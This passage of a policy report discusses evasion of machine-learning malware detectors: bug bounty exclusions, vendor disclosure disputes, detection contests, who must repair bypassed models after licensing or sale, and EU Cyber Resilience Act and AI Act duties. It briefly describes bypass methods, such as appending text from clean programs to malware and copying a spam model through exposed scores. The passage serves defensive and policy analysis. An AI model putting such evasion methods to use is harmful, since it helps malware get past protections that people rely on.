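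The timeline is Zoller's own, but it quotes Bitdefender's messages at length. It suggests that the change of mind and the secrecy caused as much trouble as the lack of money. Zoller had offered to keep reporting if Bitdefender gave credit, and the company eventually promised a place in its hall of fame.

Bounty terms can also drive away researchers whose findings do qualify. In 2022 the security company modzero found a way for an administrator to remove CrowdStrike's sensor without the required token. CrowdStrike repeatedly asked modzero to report the flaw through its bounty programme. modzero did not want to accept the programme's disclosure terms, so it published the flaw along with an account of the dispute. CrowdStrike's current terms forbid researchers to share a report until the company approves in writing. SentinelOne's terms forbid them to discuss even resolved flaws without its consent.

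Adding evasions to a bounty could leave customers less informed, because a researcher who found a general bypass might accept payment and stay silent while the vendor retrained its model without notice. If the finding is out of scope, the researcher may be freer to warn people, unless the platform's terms still apply to rejected reports, as Zoller found they did. A vendor has little justification for demanding silence about a finding it refuses to pay for.

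Criminals do pay for evasions. Sophos (2023) described research contests on criminal forums that offered considerable prizes, and disabling security products was one of the popular subjects. But this doesn't establish that researchers sell their evasions to criminals when bounties exclude them. Someone willing to deal with criminals might do so whatever a vendor paid, and there is no known case of a researcher selling an evasion because a bounty excluded it.

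The harm from publication is better documented. *Microsoft Defender Flaws Exploited on Windows, Two Left Unpatched* (Johnivan, 2026) reports that attackers were using three flaws in Defender after a researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse published ways to exploit them. Windows Central's *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* quotes the same researcher as saying that a different Windows bypass could have earned "some insane cash". These flaws were not errors by a machine-learning model, and the researcher's dispute with Microsoft is not known to have begun with a bounty exclusion.

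### Paying for methods and running contests

A vendor can avoid paying for every missed file by limiting its bounty to general bypass methods. Virus Bulletin's *Avast launches bug bounty programme* (2013) reported that Avast, an antivirus company, was offering rewards for "certain scanner bypasses", starting at $200. A bypass qualified only if it led directly to infection and Avast could not stop it with a new virus definition. Security Boulevard (2020) still listed certain scanner bypasses as eligible.

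Avast's rule is similar to ESET's exclusion of problems that a signature can solve, but Avast said explicitly that it would pay for the rest. The vendor still has to decide whether a signature is enough. It could choose 100 malicious files that its product blocks and apply the researcher's method to them. If it paid only when at least half got through, a method as effective as Skylight's would easily qualify, but a single repacked program or a generator that succeeds 8% of the time would not.

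A vendor can limit a bug bounty to a set period. From 28 January to 1 September 2025, Elastic, which sells security software, invited researchers to evade its detection rules for Windows. They had to start from a file that a user downloads and opens, and run a program of their choice within five minutes without triggering any alert. A submission that evaded one rule but triggered another did not count as a full bypass.

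Elastic's detection rules are public and handwritten, so Elastic can amend one without retraining a model. Its bug bounty excluded many techniques, including those that relied on exceptions Elastic had made to avoid false alarms. Even a full bypass earned only a "medium" rating. Elastic is not known to have published how many reports it paid for or what it changed as a result, so it's unclear whether the bounty improved detection.

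For learned detectors, the best evidence comes from the 2019 DEF CON contest mentioned earlier. It tested research models rather than any vendor's complete product, but the winning method revealed a general weakness much like the one Skylight had found in Cylance's detector. A vendor that ran a similar contest on its own detector could fix the prize money in advance and collect many evasions at once. It could then train its next model on some of the methods and use the rest to test whether the repair also stops methods the model wasn't trained on.

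## Who must fix the detector

A bypassed detector needs fixing whether or not the vendor paid for the report. The company that sells a program can usually change its code, so for most software it is clear who must make the fix. But one company may train a learned detector, a second may sell it under its own name, and a third may decide how strictly it runs. The company that can fix the detector may therefore not be the one customers expect to fix it, or the one legally required to.

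### What each party can change

The company that trained the model is best placed to retrain it, because it has the training files, the code that measures features and the clean programs it uses to check for false alarms. Cylance accepted this role in 2019 in a statement, quoted by CERT/CC, that described its models as "living models" that need "periodic retraining and field servicing". Customers could fairly take this to mean that the servicing would continue as long as they paid for the product.

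A company that licenses another's engine has fewer ways to fix a bypass. Dell's Threat Defense ran on Cylance's engine, so Dell depended on Cylance for a new model. A licensee can still block known samples, ship stricter settings, add a second detector or stop using the engine. It may also be the first to hear of a bypass, since its customers may not know whose engine they are running. If it doesn't pass the report on, the engine's maker may not learn of the bypass, and other licensees stay exposed.

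Customers usually can't change the model, but they decide whether a malicious verdict blocks a file or only raises an alert, and which files the product ignores. These choices can make a repair ineffective. If an administrator has told the product to skip a folder, malware in that folder will run however good the new model is.

A coordinator such as CERT/CC can't change any product, but it can warn other vendors that they may have the same weakness. The vendor whose detector was bypassed has little commercial reason to warn them.

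### Work passed to customers and other vendors

After its spam model was copied, Proofpoint left the repair to its customers. Its advisory recommended that they turn on recipient verification, which would stop the bounce messages that exposed the scores, and offered them a free check of their settings. It also described an optional change that would stop the product from writing the scores into email headers, but it did not offer a new model.

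Leaving recipient verification to customers is reasonable, because they know which addresses exist. It's harder to see why Proofpoint also left it to them to remove the headers. Proofpoint explained that customers mostly used the headers to see scoring results in other systems, and that removing them had "no impact on product effectiveness". If so, it could have switched them off for everyone and let customers who needed the scores switch them back on. This might have broken some customers' tools, but advance notice would have prevented most of that. Instead, the change protected only the customers who read the advisory and acted on it.

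Cylance's patch installed itself, but CERT/CC advised customers to add other layers of protection to catch whatever the patch missed.

How much a second check helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 85% of altered files get past the antivirus program, and 20% get past a mail scanner with an unrelated design. If the two make their mistakes independently, 17% of the files get past both. If the mail scanner uses the same engine under another brand, the figure could still be 85%. A customer who doesn't know which products share an engine can't tell which case applies.

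CERT/CC also advised other developers of security products to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning, and to test their models with published attack toolkits such as CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. This advice is a sensible minimum, but much of the research behind these toolkits concerned small changes to images. A detector could do well in such tests and still fail when someone adds a long block of text to a file. A vendor worried about Skylight's method would need its own test, such as adding text from popular clean programs to known malware.

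No developer had to follow this advice or reply to it. The note lists only one vendor, Cylance, so customers of other companies could not learn from it whether their own vendor had run any tests.

### When a detector changes hands

Cylance has been sold twice since its founding, and each buyer took over the job of maintaining its models. BlackBerry bought it first, then agreed on 15 December 2024 to sell it to Arctic Wolf, a US security company. IT Brief New Zealand's *Arctic Wolf finalises acquisition of BlackBerry's Cylance* (2025) reported on 4 February 2025 that the sale was complete. Arctic Wolf launched Aurora Endpoint Security when the sale closed. According to Security MEA's *Arctic Wolf Completes Acquisition of Cylance Assets*, BlackBerry remained a customer, a shareholder and a reseller to large government customers.

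To maintain a learned detector, a buyer needs its code, its training files, the old bypass reports and, ideally, people who remember why the model works as it does. Cylance's bias towards games came from an attempt to reduce false alarms. A new team that saw those false alarms return might add the same bias again without knowing that it had once caused a bypass.

When the sale was announced, Arctic Wolf's product chief, Dan Schiappa, promised that the company would keep supporting its connections to more than 15 other vendors' endpoint products (SiliconANGLE, 2024). That reassured customers who used those products, but it did not commit Arctic Wolf to retraining the models in existing Cylance installations on any schedule or for any set period.

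The sale also left some customers dealing with a company that cannot fix the detector. A government department that buys the product through BlackBerry may report a bypass to BlackBerry, which would have to pass the report to Arctic Wolf.

### Who the Cyber Resilience Act makes responsible

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places responsibility mainly on the manufacturer, which it defines as whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name or trademark. A company in Dell's position would therefore be the manufacturer of its antivirus program even though another company trained the model.

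Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities effectively, including those in components, for a support period of at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maker and fix it in its own product. If it develops a fix for the component, it must share that too.

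A licensee must therefore still deal with a bypass even if only its supplier can retrain the model. It will need a contract that entitles it to repairs, or some other way of stopping the attack. The supplier usually has its own duties, because the Act also covers software components that companies sell separately.

The Act does not count a developer as supplying the market if it gives away an open-source component for others to build into their products and makes no money from it. A company that built a paid product around a free detector of this kind could therefore be the only manufacturer with a duty to repair it. It is debatable whether a file of model weights is "software" by itself, since the Act defines software as computer code. The doubt matters less for a finished product, which contains code as well as weights.

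Retraining someone else's detector can also create duties. Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a product and supplies it to others becomes the manufacturer of the part they changed, or of the whole product if the change affects its overall security. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. Routine retraining by the original vendor would seldom do either. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, even a substantial modification does not automatically restart the support period, but the manufacturer must reconsider its length.

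After a sale such as Cylance's, the new owner is clearly the manufacturer of what it sells under its own name. A reseller has lighter duties unless it puts its own brand on the product, which makes it a manufacturer too. It is less clear who is responsible for copies that the previous owner sold. The Act requires a manufacturer that is ceasing operations to warn users if it can no longer comply, but this doesn't cover a company that sells one product line and stays in business.

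The Act doesn't require ordinary customers to repair anything, but products are judged on the assumption that customers install them properly and apply their security updates. Vendors still can't leave every protective setting to the customer, because the Act also requires a secure default configuration, so a product like Proofpoint's would probably have to hide its scores by default.

Some hosted detectors may fall outside the Act. The Act covers remote processing that an installed product needs to perform one of its functions, which would include an antivirus program's cloud scoring. A detector sold only as an online service, as Microsoft's Prompt Shields can be, would more likely come under the EU's separate rules for cloud providers.

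Vendors that exclude missed detections from their bug bounties will still need a way to receive reports about them. The Act does not require vendors to pay for these reports, but it does require a policy for coordinated disclosure and a contact point that does not rely only on automated tools.

### A draft standard for antivirus software

The Act places antivirus software among its "important" products, which face stricter checks. The European Union's *Important products with digital elements* (2025) describes the categories. Antivirus is in class I, the less strict of two classes. Vendors in this class can assess their own products if they fully apply an approved European standard. Otherwise, an outside body must assess them.

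ETSI, a European standards organisation, has drafted such a standard, *Cybersecurity requirements for software that searches for, removes, or quarantines malicious software* (2026), which was out for public consultation and voting in July. It covers how a product identifies malware only where this affects matters such as the product's exposure to attack and its need for special privileges. It does not set a minimum detection rate.

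The draft nevertheless treats evasion as a serious threat. It scores each of 23 threats by multiplying likelihood by harm, each rated from 1 to 5. For ordinary corporate networks, evasion scores 4 × 4 = 16. Only intercepted connections to the cloud and compromised distribution channels score as high.

The draft's requirements against evasion mainly protect the product around the model. They cover protection from tampering, access rights, genuine updates, recovery after a failure, and monitoring. These would help if malware tried to switch the detector off, but they would have done little about Skylight's altered files, which got good scores from the model while the product ran normally. A vendor could satisfy the draft without measuring how much altered malware its model misses.

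The standard could require each vendor to test its model against altered malware and keep the results, without setting a minimum detection rate. A fixed set of test files for measuring that rate would soon be out of date, and vendors could train their models to pass it.

The draft also separates two kinds of update. A "security update" is a software patch for a vulnerability in the product, with deadlines based on severity. A "detection rules update" contains signatures, heuristic rules or a detection database, and follows a schedule the vendor sets. Neither definition mentions retrained models, but another clause lists "detection models" beside signatures as data whose origin the product must verify, which suggests that a new model could count as a detection rules update.

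Cylance's repair would have been hard to classify. Its new parser controls changed code and look like a security update, but its changes to the model might or might not have counted as one. A vendor could therefore avoid the deadlines by retraining its model even when changing the parser would work better. The draft would be clearer if the deadlines depended on the problem rather than on which part of the product the vendor changed.

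### Must a vendor report an exploited evasion?

Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" they become aware of in their products. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the requirement covers products sold before the Act's main duties begin.

The manufacturer must report to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

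The Act treats a vulnerability as actively exploited once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used it on someone else's system without permission. Skylight's experiments would not have met this test, because the researchers ran the malware on their own machines. The duty would have arisen only if criminals had used the method and Cylance had found out.

The Act's wording is a good argument for reporting such attacks. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and an overvalued text string in a malware model fits all three words. Unlike the CVE rules, the definition doesn't exclude imperfect detection. It also doesn't require a CVE ID. *Vulnerability Coordination* compares the EU's concept with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" that the US government tracks. The US list includes only flaws with CVE IDs, so the Cylance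 bypass could not have appeared on it.

 

The Act's purpose also favours reporting, because the duty to inform users would give customers the notice that silent fixes leave out.

The argument against reporting starts from the fact that criminals get malware past antivirus programs every day. If each miss revealed a reportable vulnerability, vendors would have to send early warnings constantly, and the authorities could do little with them. From December 2027 the Act will also forbid the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. CERT/CC has written that an attacker can always fool a typical neural network with enough effort. If that general weakness counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, no vendor could lawfully sell a detector built on such a network.

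These consequences rule out treating every error as a vulnerability, but they don't rule out reporting a specific method that works on most malware. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". Skylight's string would meet that definition, but models' general tendency to make mistakes would not. The most reasonable reading is therefore that vendors don't have to report isolated misses, but should report a repeatable method once they have reliable evidence that criminals are using it.

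Suppose a vendor's analysts confirm at 9 a.m. on a Monday that a criminal group is adding the same block of text to all its malware and most of the altered files evade the vendor's detector. On this reading, the early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and the fuller notice by 9 a.m. on Thursday. A signature added on Monday afternoon is arguably a mitigating measure, so the final report could be due two weeks later, before a new model is ready. On the opposite reading, the vendor could add the signature without notifying anyone.

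The outcome also depends on what the vendor knows. An automatic system might add signatures for all the group's files overnight without anyone noticing what they have in common. The vendor would then know about the files but perhaps not about the weakness. A competitor that investigated why its model had failed would learn more and so have more to report, which gives vendors a reason not to investigate.

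The Act separately requires reports of severe incidents, which include those that could lead to malicious code running on a customer's network. The incident must also affect, or be capable of affecting, the product's ability to protect data or functions, so malware that an antivirus program misses does not automatically count. A miss usually shows the limits of that ability without reducing it. Malware that gets through and then disables the detector is a much clearer case of a severe incident.

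A vendor that is unsure can report voluntarily, and so can a researcher. Under the Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase the notifier's liability. If an outsider reports an actively exploited vulnerability, the response team must tell the manufacturer. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) discusses how the Act changes the way public authorities coordinate such reports. This change gives researchers another route when a vendor does not answer. ENISA can add a publicly known vulnerability to the European database after a fix is available, if the manufacturer agrees.

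The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, but Jones Day expects national authorities to use it to interpret the Act consistently. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) says it changes no obligation or date. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would create a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including the Act, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*. This would change where vendors send their reports, but would not determine whether an evasion is reportable.

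### The AI Act and vendors' claims

The EU's AI Act, also from 2024, addresses evasion more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and the attacks it lists include inputs designed to make a model err. This requirement probably doesn't apply to most malware detectors. Under Recital 55, which concerns AI in critical infrastructure, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. So an antivirus program on a power company's computers would not count as high-risk merely because it runs there.

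A product that is high-risk for other reasons may also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. Meeting that Act's security requirements can then satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the required level of protection. The product must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

Neither law sets a detection rate for ordinary antivirus software, so customers may turn to the vendor's promises. A vendor can advertise protection against unknown malware while warning in its contract that no product detects everything. Both statements can be true, and the warning may limit the compensation a customer can recover after an attack.

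The warning has less effect on the vendor's duties under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer must base its risk assessment partly on the product's intended purpose, which the Act defines by sales materials as well as instructions. A company that advertises its model as the customer's main defence would find it hard to argue in that assessment that other products will catch what the model misses.

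The Act's design requirements, as ETSI reproduces them, let the vendor and customer agree to different terms only for the default settings of products made to order for a business. A general disclaimer in a standard contract does not fit that exception. If a bypass counts as a vulnerability, the vendor must therefore handle it whatever the contract says about missed malware.
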